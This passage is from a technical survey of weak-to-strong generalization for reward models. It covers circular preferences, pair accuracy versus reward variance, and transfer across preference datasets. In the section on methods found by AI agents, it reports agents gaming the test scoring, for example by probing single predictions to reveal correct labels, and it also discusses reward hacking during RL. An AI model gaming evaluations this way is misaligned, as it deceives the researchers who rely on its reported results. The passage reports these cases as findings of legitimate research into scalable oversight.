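Rewriting one of the responses is more promising. Suppose the supervisor is biased towards long replies and prefers a padded, unhelpful answer to a short, helpful one. If researchers remove the padding, the supervisor may pick the helpful answer, while the correct label stays the same. Lang and colleagues did something similar in their film-review test, where they replaced the one word that had misled the supervisor. Rewriting would work less well when people only slightly prefer one response, because a small change in wording could also change which one they prefer.

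### Preferences that go in a circle

Realizability requires that some setting of the student's parameters reproduces the true preferences. A reward model can fail to meet this requirement no matter how large it is. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 60% of the time. A reward model that scores A above B and B above C must also score A above C, so it gets the last pair wrong. Every other ranking also gets at least one pair wrong.

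Such circles can arise when different qualities decide different comparisons, as *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012) explains. They can also arise from a mixture of people who are each fairly consistent. Suppose three equally large groups rank the responses A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, and each group follows its own ranking in 80% of comparisons. The first and third groups then choose A over B 80% of the time and the second does so 20% of the time, so A wins (80 + 20 + 80)/3 = 60% of comparisons overall. B beats C and C beats A at the same rate.

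If the three pairs are equally common, the reward model that fits these preferences best gives all three responses the same score. It predicts 50% for every pair, and its loss is only 0.02 nats per pair higher than that of the true probabilities. Realizability almost holds when measured by loss, but the model doesn't identify which response people prefer in any of the pairs.

The same example violates convexity. A reward model can fit any one group's ranking, but if we average the probabilities of three such models, the result ranks A above B, B above C and C above A, which no single reward model can do. Mulgund and Pabbaraju's remedy of averaging the probabilities of many output layers could represent some circular preferences, but it would no longer provide a single score for reinforcement learning to maximize.

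Bradley–Terry scores can also fail to match preferences that form a consistent ranking. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, the formula implies that A beats C 69% of the time. If A actually beats C only 60% of the time, the scores can order all three pairs correctly but can't match all three probabilities. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) describes such preferences as having a cyclic component even though they are transitive.

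One alternative is to give each response several numbers instead of one and compute the preference from both sets. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) explains how this allows circular preferences while still reversing the prediction when the responses swap places. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) reports that a model of this kind, based on Gemma-2B-it, predicts circular preferences better than an ordinary reward model. The researchers built the test data to contain them, so the result doesn't show how common they are. A dataset with only one pair for each prompt can't contain circular preferences.

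The limits of a single score can even help a student. Suppose the true order is A, B, C, and a supervisor that judges pairs directly gives these probabilities:

| Pair | Supervisor | Student |
|---|---|---|
| A better than B | 90% | 60% |
| B better than C | 90% | 60% |
| A better than C | 40% (wrong) | 70% |

The student column shows the closest Bradley–Terry fit under the usual training loss. The student can't reproduce the supervisor's circular preferences, and because the supervisor was least sure about its wrong judgement, the student learns the right order, although it is less confident about the first two pairs. This is pseudolabel correction, by much the same mechanism as in the misfit theorem. It can't happen within a prompt when the supervisor is a reward model, because a reward model's preferences are never circular. All the preference experiments described below used reward models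 as supervisors.

### The first reward-model experiments

Burns and colleagues included reward modelling in their 2023 experiments because it is the step at which human judgement enters ordinary training. They used OpenAI's dataset for training ChatGPT's reward models, in which people had compared two or more replies in the same conversation. They scored each model by the share of pairs it ordered as the people had. They did not train a chat model with the resulting rewards.

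Reward models trained on weak labels had a performance gap recovered (PGR) of only about 0.1, and almost never above 0.2, even when supervisor and student were close in size. Adding intermediate models, so that each supervised a slightly larger one, had helped on chess puzzles but made no difference for reward models.

When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell before it had seen all the training data once. No example had repeated, so the student can't have been memorizing individual labels. It seems to have been learning the supervisor's systematic errors. Stopping each run at its most accurate point raised PGR by about 0.05, but finding that point requires correct labels, and Burns and colleagues call this cheating.

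*Generative fine-tuning* helped more. Before weak training, they fine-tuned the student to write the replies in the comparison data, including the ones people had ranked worst, without using any preference labels. This raised PGR by roughly 0.1 to 0.2, measured against a ceiling model given the same extra training. Combined with the ideal stopping point, it brought PGR to about 0.3 to 0.4, similar to the results on the other tasks. Finding that stopping point requires correct labels, so this figure isn't the result of a usable method.

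### Was the task not salient enough?

Burns and colleagues introduced generative fine-tuning to test an idea about *salience*. A concept is salient if the student already represents it in an easily usable form. The student might then need weak labels only to identify the concept, not to learn it. On this view, a pretrained model easily distinguishes positive from negative film reviews but has no equally clear notion of which chat reply a rater would prefer. Reading and writing many such replies might make that notion clearer.

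The rise in PGR is weak evidence for this, because generative fine-tuning could raise PGR without changing what the student gets from the weak labels. In an invented example, the supervisor scores 60%, the student 61% and the ceiling 70%, so PGR is 0.1. If the extra training adds 2 points to both student and ceiling, the scores become 63% and 72%, and PGR rises to 3/12 = 0.25. Something similar could have happened in the experiment, because the supervisor did not receive the extra training. The replies may also have come from people or stronger models, and the researchers acknowledge that training on them could have leaked some information about good answers.

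They proposed measuring salience by how well a linear classifier can read the correct label from the model's internal activations. On some of their yes-or-no language tasks, this classifier was 72% accurate on the original model, 78% after weak training, and 82% after full fine-tuning on correct labels. So weak training made the correct answer easier to read, even though the labels were flawed. But they did not report this measurement for reward modelling, where it would be most useful for testing the salience explanation. They list the difference between reward models and the other tasks as an open question.

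Later evidence from smaller models is more favourable to the idea. In the Pythia and OLMo checkpoint experiments, which also used preference pairs, a linear classifier's accuracy predicted much of the variation in how well students learned from weak labels. But those students were linear layers on frozen models, whereas Burns and colleagues trained the whole student.

### Longer training and calibration

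Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied what happens as the student gets closer to its supervisor. One of their theorems, similar to the bound in *On Weak-to-Strong Generalization and f-Divergence*, shows that the student's and supervisor's errors can't be far apart when the misfit is small.

A second theorem concerns *calibration*, which matters when people disagree. A calibrated model that gives A a 70% chance in many different pairs is right about 70% of them. For two classes, the theorem can be written as

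$$|\mathrm{ECE}(s)-\mathrm{ECE}(w)|\le\sqrt{1-e^{-\mathrm{KL}(w\|s)}},$$

where ECE, the expected calibration error, is the average difference between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. A misfit of just 0.01 nats allows the two models' calibration errors to differ by 0.10. In the team's tests of longer training, the two supervisors had calibration errors of only 0.042 and 0.049, so the bound says little unless the student copies its supervisor very closely.

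The experiments used 12,000 pairs from CAI-Harmless, split equally between training on correct labels, weak supervision and testing. Each pair has a preferred response to a prompt and a more harmful, rejected one. The models were four sizes each of GPT-2 and Pythia, with up to about 1.5 billion parameters. Students did better with better supervisors. With more passes over the training data, the students' accuracy fell towards the supervisor's, and GPT-2-XL ended up below its supervisor, GPT-2-Base, which was right on 90.95% of pairs. Calibration improved over the same period, meaning that the students' confidence matched their accuracy more closely.

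The decline resembles the overfitting that Burns and colleagues saw, though theirs began within the first pass. The two tasks otherwise differ a lot. The smallest Pythia model, with 70 million parameters, was already right on 92.45% of the CAI-Harmless pairs. If raters had been split 70 to 30 on typical pairs, no model could have scored so high. The dataset must therefore consist mostly of clear cases, which makes it a poor test of what happens when the true label is a probability. It also leaves students less than 8 points to improve.

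The paper also has a misfit theorem, which applies to models that output one positive number per input, rescaled so that the numbers for all inputs add up to 1. The theorem does not cover preference pairs. The researchers tested it on synthetic data, where the gain was close to the misfit.

### Reverse losses on preference data

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) proved a version for classifiers in *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*. Their result is essentially the reverse-KL inequality that Mulgund and Pabbaraju found independently, and it also assumes convexity and realizability. The paper suggests that convexity is reasonable when only the last linear layer changes. For a reward model, though, changing only that layer makes the set of possible scores convex, while the theorem needs the set of possible probabilities to be convex.

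The researchers compared four losses, the forward and reverse versions of KL divergence and cross-entropy. They used the same GPT-2 and Pythia models on CAI-Harmless and on the single-turn helpfulness pairs of HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences. They trained each student for one pass over 4,000 weakly labelled pairs and repeated every run with three random seeds. Each model family has four sizes, which allow six combinations of supervisor and larger student, so the two datasets give 12 settings per family.

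| Comparison | GPT-2 | Pythia |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL beat forward KL | 12 of 12 | – |
| Reverse cross-entropy at least matched forward | 10 of 12 | – |
| Reverse losses beat forward losses | – | 7 of 12 |

The results for GPT-2 are consistent, but fair coin tosses would produce at least 7 wins in 12 about 39% of the time. Only bar charts give the sizes of the differences, so the printed counts show how often reverse losses won but not whether the gains were large enough to matter. Yao and colleagues suggest that Pythia supervisors made fewer errors for the reverse losses to suppress.

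Their explanation for reverse KL's advantage fits tasks with many classes better than preference pairs. Reverse KL lets the student ignore the supervisor's unreliable probabilities for unlikely classes, but a preference pair has only two classes. If the supervisor assigns a 60% probability to response A being preferred, forward and reverse KL are both lowest when the student does the same. They can still produce different students when a student can't match all its labels or, as here, training stops after one pass through the data.

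For the same 60% label, reverse cross-entropy instead has its minimum at 100%, so it pushes the student to be certain of whichever response the supervisor favours. This may work a little like the auxiliary confidence loss, and it does no harm if accuracy is the only measure. But if 60% was the true share of people who preferred A, the student loses that information. The theory also offers little support here, because the corresponding bound contains an extra ln 2, or 0.69 nats, which is the entire loss of a model that answers 50% for every pair.

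With two classes, the confidence loss is usable again. In a smaller test with GPT-2 on CAI-Harmless, adding it helped slightly, and the reverse cross-entropy version consistently did better than the ordinary cross-entropy version.

Students trained with reverse losses matched or beat their supervisors in 10 of 12 settings for each model family. The researchers count this as support for the misfit theorem, which predicts more specifically that the loss falls by at least the misfit. The reported results are accuracies, so they don't test that prediction. The two failures in each family are also compatible with the theorem, since its premises may not have held. The researchers acknowledge that the models were small and that reverse KL might amplify a supervisor's severe mistakes.

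### A theory of learning the right feature

The theorems so far take the student's representation as given. Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, instead ask how training on weak rewards could change it, which brings the theory closer to the idea of salience. They represent a prompt and response together as a vector *x* with *d* coordinates and assume that the true reward is a sum of *K* parts:

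$$r^*(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k^*(\theta_k\cdot x).$$

Each part is a task, such as being harmless or clear, and depends only on the component of *x* along one direction $\theta_k$. The strong model is a two-layer neural network with a separate group of neurons for each task. Pretraining has narrowed each direction down to a subspace of *s* dimensions, with *s* much smaller than *d*, but the network hasn't yet learned the direction for the target task. The weak model is a small network that has specialized in the target task and has nearly learned its direction.

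During training, the strong model generates its own inputs, nearly all of them in the target task's subspace, and the weak model gives each one a reward. The algorithm then limits this reward *z* to a small range and replaces it with $z e^z$, which makes the correct direction easier to detect. Awano and Suzuki prove that many of the target neurons line up closely with that direction after about $s^{3/2}$ steps, ignoring logarithmic factors, and that this number doesn't depend on *d*. They also prove that neurons for other tasks keep most of what they had learned, as long as those tasks have more neurons than the target task or contribute less to the reward.

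This is generalization in a different sense from the one PGR measures. The bound includes the weak model's error, so it guarantees no better accuracy on the target direction than the weak model has. The strong model's advantage is that it learns the target task while keeping other abilities the weak model never had.

The paper contrasts this with standard fine-tuning on correct rewards, which can overwrite other tasks whose directions are similar to the target's. But standard fine-tuning also draws inputs from the whole *d*-dimensional space and does not transform the rewards. The advantage therefore comes from how the algorithm chooses inputs and processes rewards, and there is no reason to think correct rewards would do worse than weak ones under the same procedure.

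A simulation agreed with the theory. It had 1,024 input dimensions, 128-dimensional subspaces and two tasks whose directions had a correlation of 0.3. After 10,000 steps of weak-to-strong training, target neurons with a suitable starting point had an alignment of about 0.95 with the correct direction, where 1 is perfect. Neurons for the other task kept an alignment of about 1.0 with their own direction. Under standard fine-tuning, the target neurons had not converged after 20 million steps, and neurons for the other task had drifted to an alignment of about 0.8 with the target direction.

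Awano and Suzuki use the theory to interpret the generative fine-tuning of Burns and colleagues. Training on relevant replies may concentrate the strong model's inputs in the target subspace, which lowers the smallest error the theorem allows. It may also pull neurons for other tasks towards that subspace and make forgetting worse. Measuring the student's other abilities before and after this training could test for that side effect. The theory only loosely matches the 2023 experiments, because the student in those experiments learned from a fixed set of comparisons and did not generate its own inputs.

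The theory also assumes that the weak model supplies a reward for each response, whereas a preference pair shows only which of two responses has the higher reward. The proof covers the first layer of the network but not the second, which combines the features into a score, so it doesn't guarantee that the student's final rewards are accurate. For the target task, the reward must also be an even function, meaning that it has the same value at x and −x. That excludes the simplest kind of preference, in which more of some quality, such as clarity, is always better.

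## Whether a gain on preference pairs carries over to new data and to use

The misfit and expansion theorems bound the student's error on the kind of inputs that the supervisor labelled. They guarantee nothing elsewhere, and a gain can become a loss even if only the mix of inputs changes. Suppose 90% of the training pairs concern everyday questions and 10% technical ones, while the new data have 20% and 80%:

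| | Everyday pairs | Technical pairs | Training mix | New mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 70% | 80% | 71% | 78% |
| Student | 80% | 60% | 78% | 64% |

The student is 7 points ahead on the training mix and 14 points behind on the new one, although neither model has changed. Real preference datasets also differ in what their raters consider a good reply. Even on familiar data, a reward model that orders pairs correctly may work poorly for training another model.

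### Trained on one preference dataset, tested on another

*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* tests how well weakly trained reward models transfer. It uses three datasets about helpfulness (Anthropic Helpful, HelpSteer3 and UltraFeedback) and three about harmlessness (Anthropic Harmless, PKU-SafeRLHF and RAIL). On each dataset, the researchers trained a supervisor, a student and a ceiling in the usual way, both with a 1B Llama model supervising an 8B one and with a 1.7B Qwen model supervising an 8B one. They then tested every model on its own dataset and, without further training, on the other two in the same category.

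These are the accuracies of the Llama models trained on HelpSteer3. The last row shows the strong model trained on correct labels from whichever dataset it is tested on.

| | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 74.0 | 53.0 | 63.9 |
| Student | 75.7 | 54.4 | 68.7 |
| Ceiling | 79.3 | 61.0 | 73.5 |
| Strong model trained on the test dataset | 79.3 | 72.6 | 77.3 |

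On Anthropic Helpful, the student was barely better than guessing. But its supervisor was worse still, and the ceiling also lost 18 points.

The same is true of the results as a whole. Averaging the paper's accuracy figures, students beat their supervisors by 1.2 points on their own dataset and by 2.4 points on the others. They fell below their supervisors in three of the 12 home tests, but in only one of the 24 transfers, and there by just 0.04 points. The ceilings' average gains were 2.2 and 3.6 points, so the students recovered about 54% of the gap at home and 68% elsewhere. (PGRs for single datasets are less useful here. With Qwen on PKU-SafeRLHF, the ceiling was only 0.08 points above the supervisor, so a gain of 0.8 points gives a PGR of about 10.)

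On average, the gain from weak training carried over to new data, but accuracy did not. On a new dataset, students scored 6.37 points below a strong model trained on that dataset's correct labels. A strong model trained on the original dataset's correct labels scored 5.22 points below that same model. Weak labels accounted for the other 1.15 points, compared with 1.01 points on the original dataset. Individual cases could be much worse. For example, a Llama student trained on Anthropic Harmless gained 3.1 points on that dataset but nothing on RAIL, where a strong model trained on correct labels gained 1.8.

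Some of the 5.22 points may come from differences in labeling rather than a failure to generalize. The Anthropic Helpful labels come from people choosing between two replies, whereas UltraFeedback relies on GPT-4's ratings of several qualities. If the two methods would label the same pair differently, no reward model can match both labels, and in the terms of the misfit theorem, the target has changed. Average prompt length also differs, from 565 tokens in HelpSteer3 to 162 in Anthropic Helpful, and the experiments can't separate these causes. Having both people and GPT-4 label the same pairs would show how much of the 5.22 points comes from disagreement between them.

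### Does weak training damage the representation?

The researchers suggest that fine-tuning on weak labels pulls the student's internal representation towards features that are useful only on the training dataset. To counter this, their method, ANCHOR, keeps a frozen copy of the pretrained student and adds a penalty to the loss. The penalty is the average squared distance between the fine-tuned student's and the frozen copy's final-layer representations of the response.

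ANCHOR reduced the average shortfall due to weak labels from 1.15 to 0.23 points on new datasets. On the original datasets, the average shortfall fell from 1.01 to −0.11 points, which is slightly better than training on correct labels. Since ANCHOR helped at least as much on the original datasets, it may be a general way to limit overfitting rather than a specific fix for poor transfer. It might also improve a model trained on correct labels, and part of the shortfall would then reappear when measured against that better model.

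The researchers froze the students trained on HelpSteer3 and fitted a linear classifier to each one's representations, using correct labels. On HelpSteer3, the classifier was 75.2% accurate for the anchored student and 71.1% for the ordinary one. On Anthropic Helpful, the figures were 60.0% and 55.1%. So the anchored student's representations kept more usable information about preferences. However, the strongest of three penalties kept the representation closest to the original and generally gave the worst reward models, so staying close isn't enough. The researchers don't claim that drift is the only cause of poor transfer. With Qwen trained on HelpSteer3, even the ceiling did worse than the supervisor on Anthropic Helpful, and the anchored student did worse than both.

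### A supervisor on unfamiliar ground

The shift can also come earlier, when the supervisor labels data unlike the data it learned from. For example, a person who judges everyday replies well might be asked to judge medical ones. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* studies this case. In its image experiments, this shift often left the student performing worse than its supervisor. Results were better in the preference experiments.

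There, reward models with 0.5 billion parameters chose the better response in each pair, and a 7B student trained on these choices with DPO. GPT-4o then compared each trained model's replies with its replies from before DPO. The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred the new replies.

| Supervisor's training data → student's data | Supervisor | Student, one supervisor | Student, three equal supervisors | Student, three weighted supervisors | Ceiling |
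|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness → harmlessness | 59.8 | 61.5 | 61.4 | 63.6 | 67.0 |
| Helpfulness → harmlessness | 59.8 | 61.4 | 62.7 | 64.0 | 67.0 |
| Summaries → human-like chat | 57.5 | 67.9 | 68.1 | 70.4 | 83.0 |

With one supervisor, PGR on harmlessness was 0.23 without a shift and 0.22 with one. These similar values are weak evidence that the gain carries over, because the students in the shifted experiment had three times as much training data. The paper also reports the same supervisor score in both rows, although one supervisor was trained on harmlessness pairs and the other on helpfulness pairs. With 1,000 test prompts, chance alone can easily move a win rate by 1.5 points in a single run, which is about as much as the student gained.

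The weighted column gives results for RAVEN, the paper's remedy. The student first trains on examples that all the supervisors label alike. Training then alternates between updating the student and updating the supervisors' weights, and a supervisor gains weight if its labels match the student's current predictions. In the image experiments, the most accurate supervisor usually ended up with the highest weight, even though the method never uses ground-truth labels.

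RAVEN's weighting can work when the supervisors' errors are scattered, because the student then learns mostly what they have in common, and the best supervisor is the one closest to that. But a supervisor's weight depends on agreement rather than accuracy. If two of three supervisors prefer padded answers, the student will probably learn to prefer them too, and the third supervisor will get less weight even though it is right. The three supervisors here differed only in their random seeds, which makes shared errors likely. RAVEN also makes the DPO loss depend on the supervisors' confidence, which may explain some of its advantage over equal weights.

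### Methods found by AI agents

Wen and colleagues combined both kinds of test in one score. Their supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and their student was Qwen3-4B-Base. For chat preferences, they trained the models on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 and tested them on pairs from those datasets, RM-Bench and RewardBench 2. Two of the researchers tuned four published methods by hand for seven days and reached a best PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, using about 800 agent-hours in total, for roughly $18,000.

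The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so test scores guided their search, and 0.97 is the best of many attempts on the test set. Some agents exploited the scoring directly. One trained with many random seeds, kept the model with the best test score and used it to train the next. Others changed a single prediction and checked whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that the team detected and disqualified the hacks it describes.

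A better test is whether the methods work on tasks that the agents hadn't optimized for. The team applied two of them to mathematics and code, allowing new settings but no changes to the method:

| | Chat preferences | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best method | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Second method | – | 0.75 | below 0 |

The mathematics and code tests are verification tasks, so a PGR of 0.94 doesn't mean the student learned to solve problems. The second method failed on code because it depends heavily on the student's predictions before training, which were much weaker on code than on mathematics.

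The two datasets also had shortcuts, which is why the team didn't use them for the main search. In mathematics, agents could rely on the most common answer. In code, the solutions came from several language models, and agents worked out which solutions probably came from the same model and which models were more often right. Agents also ran the programs on their own tests. The test problems were different from the training problems and, in code, harder, but methods that relied on patterns in the data still did well on them. Testing on new problems therefore does little to rule out shortcuts if the solutions were collected in the same way. The transferred methods came from chat data and weren't designed around these patterns, but a student could still have picked up the style of a particular model.

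The team tried EM Posterior on a chat-helpfulness dataset with Claude Sonnet 4, a production model, and the 0.5-point gain was within the noise. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but according to the technical post, EM Posterior had a PGR of 0.78 on the original chat data, well below that of the best method, which remains untested at production scale.

### Labels that agree with their neighbours

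Two of the agents' methods come close to testing ideas from the theory. The first, Overlap Density, chooses which weak labels to keep. Each training example gets a score that combines how many of its nearest neighbours in the pretrained student's embedding space have the same weak label, how well a simple classifier can predict that label from the embedding, how crowded the surrounding region is, and whether the supervisor was moderately confident. The student trains on the best-scoring half. On chat preferences, this gave a PGR of 0.75.

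This resembles expansion, the condition that wrongly labelled inputs have enough correctly labelled neighbours. Suppose a pair has a wrong label and eight of its ten neighbours have the opposite, correct one. Its agreement score is 0.2, so the method will probably drop it. Now suppose the supervisor always prefers the longer reply, and eleven similar pairs all have the same wrong label. Each agrees with all ten of its neighbours, so the method will probably keep them. The method can remove errors where expansion holds, but not where the supervisor makes the same mistake throughout a region.

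The high PGR is therefore some evidence that many errors were isolated in the student's embeddings. It doesn't measure expansion, because the method never checks which labels are correct. A label that disagrees with its neighbours may belong to an unusual pair, and any of the other three signals might account for much of the gain.

The result raises a problem for the theory, which assumes that the student gives neighbouring inputs the same label. If it did, it would correct isolated errors by itself, and removing them first would have little benefit. Yet most of the ordinary baselines, including plain weak training, had a PGR of only about 0.2. One explanation is that the student learns isolated errors when it trains on them. Researchers could check this by using the correct labels to find the isolated errors, training the student on all the weak labels, and counting how many of those errors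 it repeats.

### A model of the supervisor's errors

EM Posterior keeps all the examples but replaces their labels. It first asks the untrained student which response is better, using several prompts and both orders of the responses. It then estimates how reliable the supervisor is on each kind of example, given the supervisor's confidence and how clearly and consistently the student chose. Bayes' rule combines the two. If the student gives response A a probability *p* of being better, and the supervisor chooses B on a type of pair where it is right with probability *a*, then

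$$P(A\text{ is better}) = \frac{p(1-a)}{p(1-a)+(1-p)a}.$$

| Student's probability for A | Supervisor's reliability | New probability for A after the supervisor picks B |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 60% | 61% |
| 70% | 80% | 37% |
| 50% | 60% | 40% |

The method overturns the supervisor's choice only when the student's confidence, *p*, is greater than the supervisor's reliability, *a*. It then trains the student on the new labels, uses the trained student's predictions to re-estimate the supervisor's reliability, and repeats this once.

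The last row of the table explains the result on Claude Sonnet 4, where the untrained model's preferences were too weak to correct many labels. When *p* is close to 50%, the method keeps the choice of any supervisor that is right more than half the time. Wen and colleagues suspect that they failed to elicit the model's knowledge, because they had it name A or B without reasoning first.

Expansion theory uses a single error rate for each class. EM Posterior more realistically lets the rate vary between examples, but its correction doesn't depend on neighbouring examples, so its success isn't evidence for expansion. Much of that success comes from what the student knew before training.

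The method also has no correct labels to check its estimate of the supervisor's reliability. It relies on the student's initial judgement being informative and on the student and supervisor making different mistakes. If both models score padded replies higher, they will agree on those pairs, and the method will estimate that the supervisor is reliable there.

### Equally accurate reward models can teach differently

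So far, success has mostly meant choosing the better of two given responses. But in reinforcement learning, a reward model scores responses that the student writes, and both the order of the scores and the size of the differences between them matter.

Suppose a student answers a question with response A 20% of the time, B 40% and C 40%. It almost never writes D, which is gibberish. The true order from best to worst is A, B, C, D. The table compares four reward models. As in the earlier example with four checkers, the update to each response is its probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward.

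| Scores for A, B, C, D | Pairs in the right order | Update to A | Update to B | Update to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0 | 6 of 6 | +0.10 | 0 | −0.10 |
| 1, 0.98, 0.97, 0 | 6 of 6 | +0.004 | 0 | −0.004 |
| 1, 0.25, 0.5, 0 | 5 of 6 | +0.10 | −0.10 | 0 |
| 0.5, 1, 0.25, 0 | 5 of 6 | −0.02 | +0.16 | −0.14 |

The first two reward models are both perfectly accurate and use the same range of scores, but the first initially moves the student 25 times as fast. The second mainly separates gibberish from everything else, which is of no use to a student that doesn't write gibberish. The other two are also equally accurate, yet one still leads the student to A and the other leads it to B. (Some training methods divide each update by the spread of the rewards, which would fix the second model's slowness but would also magnify any noise in its scores.)

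Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove a general version of the first comparison. They define *reward variance* as the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to the student's own responses. In the example, it is 0.075 for the first model and 0.00012 for the second. They show that the time needed to raise the average true reward by a fixed amount is at least of order

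$$\big(\text{reward variance}\big)^{-1/3},$$

however accurate the reward model is. A perfectly accurate model can therefore be arbitrarily slow, while one that gets almost every pair wrong can be fast if it gives a high score to one good response. And because the variance depends on what the student writes, the best reward model for one student may be a poor one for another.

They tested this with Pythia-2.8B, an older language model, and used a separate high-quality reward model as the true reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of pairs from the UltraFeedback dataset and pairs written by the student, and made a sixth by moving the true rewards closer together without changing their order.

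| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the student's responses | Accuracy on dataset responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the student's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on an equal mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on dataset responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True rewards, squeezed together | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

After one pass of training, the student's gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on dataset responses. The negative correlation is partly due to the squeezed model, which the researchers built to be accurate and slow, so it isn't a general rule. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94. Accuracy matters more as training goes on, because the student can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes (*reward hacking*), and the true reward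 can then stop rising or even fall.

The third row of the table matters most for weak-to-strong experiments. Of the five trained models, the reward model trained only on dataset responses was the most accurate on the dataset and the least accurate on what the student wrote. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* and Wen and colleagues measure accuracy on responses already in the datasets. A model could have a PGR close to 1 on such pairs and still be poor at judging a strong student's own responses, which may all be better than anything in the supervisor's training data.

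### Choosing a response and training on the reward

Pair accuracy is a better guide when the reward model only has to choose among finished responses. In *best-of-N* selection, a language model writes *N* responses and the reward model picks one. Razin and colleagues point out that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for this, even if its scores are close together.

*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* includes a small test with four responses to each UltraFeedback prompt. A Llama student trained with ordinary weak supervision picked the best response 45.2% of the time after training on HelpSteer3 and 44.2% after training on Anthropic Helpful, compared with 25% for guessing. Anchoring raised the average over three training datasets by 2.2 points, so some of the improvement on pairs carried over to choosing among four responses.

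A reward model that does well at selecting responses can still fail when used for training. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), three kinds of reward model did about equally well at best-of-N. When the researchers used them to train a 1B Llama model with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning method, two of the three soon made it worse through reward hacking. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, explains why this can happen. Training shifts the student toward responses that the reward model scores highly, including those it overrates. A fixed set of test pairs may contain few of these overrated responses.

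How well accuracy on preference pairs predicts the trained model's performance also depends on which pairs are used. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trained the same 8B model with each of 17 reward models. The reward models' accuracy on the CARE benchmark explained more than 60% of the variation in the trained models' performance, while their accuracy on M-RewardBench explained less than 10%.

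A reward model's mistakes can sometimes help the student. Suppose a student writes an excellent response 5% of the time, a mediocre one 45% and a bad one 50%, with true rewards of 1, 0.6 and 0. Under the true rewards, the first updates are +0.034 for the excellent response and +0.126 for the mediocre one, so the student mostly becomes mediocre. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response 0, the updates become about +0.048 and −0.023, and the student learns the excellent response faster.

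Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, prove that in a simplified setting with a single prompt and exact updates, a mediocre response can delay training for an arbitrarily long time. They also show that errors on responses the student hardly ever writes have little effect. They therefore designed versions of pair accuracy that weight each mistake by how much it would harm a particular student. These usually predicted training results better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

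## Whole responses as labels: open-ended generation

An open-ended question such as "How do I keep a nature journal?" has no answer key. Researchers therefore use a judge, usually another language model, to score a model's reply or compare it with a reference, and these judgments replace accuracy in every quantity the theory needs. A pseudolabel is wrong if the judge rejects it, the ceiling is a model trained on human data, and the gain is the difference between two of the judge's scores.

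A judge that gives higher scores to long replies can distort PGR if training changed the models' styles by different amounts. Suppose the supervisor, student and ceiling deserve scores of 50, 56 and 60, so PGR is 0.6. If the judge adds 5 points to all three for length, PGR stays the same. If only the student has learned to write at length, its score becomes 61 and PGR rises to 1.1, although the content is no better. Weak training can easily create such differences, because the student learns the supervisor's style along with everything else.

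### Weak labels that outscore human ones

Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, used small models in place of human annotators. They trained a 0.5B Qwen reward model on 30% of the human choices in a preference dataset, then used it as the supervisor to label the remaining 70%. They first trained the student to imitate the responses the supervisor preferred, then trained it on preferences with DPO. They trained a second student the same way on the same 70%, but with the human choices.

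They also gave each pair a weight in the DPO loss. If the supervisor scores one response higher than the other by Δ, the weight is

$$2\sigma(\Delta)-1.$$

A difference of 0.1 gives a weight of 0.05, a difference of 1 gives 0.46, and a difference of 3 gives 0.91, so the student learns mostly from the pairs where the supervisor is confident.

In one test, Afzali and colleagues used the Stanford Human Preference dataset, which consists of Reddit posts with pairs of human-written comments, labelled by users' votes. They trained students with 7 and 14 billion parameters on four forums (academia, baking, engineering and philosophy). A preference model called SteamSHP then compared each student's replies before and after DPO. It favoured the later replies 53.9% of the time when students were trained on human labels, 55.8% with weak labels and 56.6% with weighted weak labels.

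Weighted weak labels beat human labels in all eight combinations of forum and student. Compared with unweighted weak labels, they did better on every forum with the 7B student but worse on two of the four with the 14B student. All the effects are small, since a score of 50% would mean no improvement from DPO as measured by SteamSHP.

Here the student trained on human labels, which would be the ceiling in an ordinary weak-to-strong experiment, scores below the student trained on weak labels. The supervisor has no score because it only labels pairs and writes no replies, but invented scores can illustrate the effect on PGR.

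| Supervisor's score (invented) | PGR of the student at 55.8 | PGR of a worse student at 53.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 50.0 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| 53.5 | 5.8 | −1.3 |
| 54.5 | −2.2 | 2.5 |

In the last row, the student that beats both the supervisor and the ceiling has a negative PGR, and the student that is worse than both has a PGR of 2.5. The formula makes sense only if the ceiling scores higher than the supervisor, which an answer key makes likely but a judge does not.

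Label error is just as unclear. On other datasets, the 0.5B supervisor agreed with the human choices on only about 61% to 65% of pairs. If the human choices are correct, more than a third of the weak labels are wrong, and it is odd that the students learned more from them. But people disagree, and a model trained on thousands of their choices may learn what those choices have in common and less of their noise. The weak labels could then be closer to the majority's preferences than the individual human choices are.

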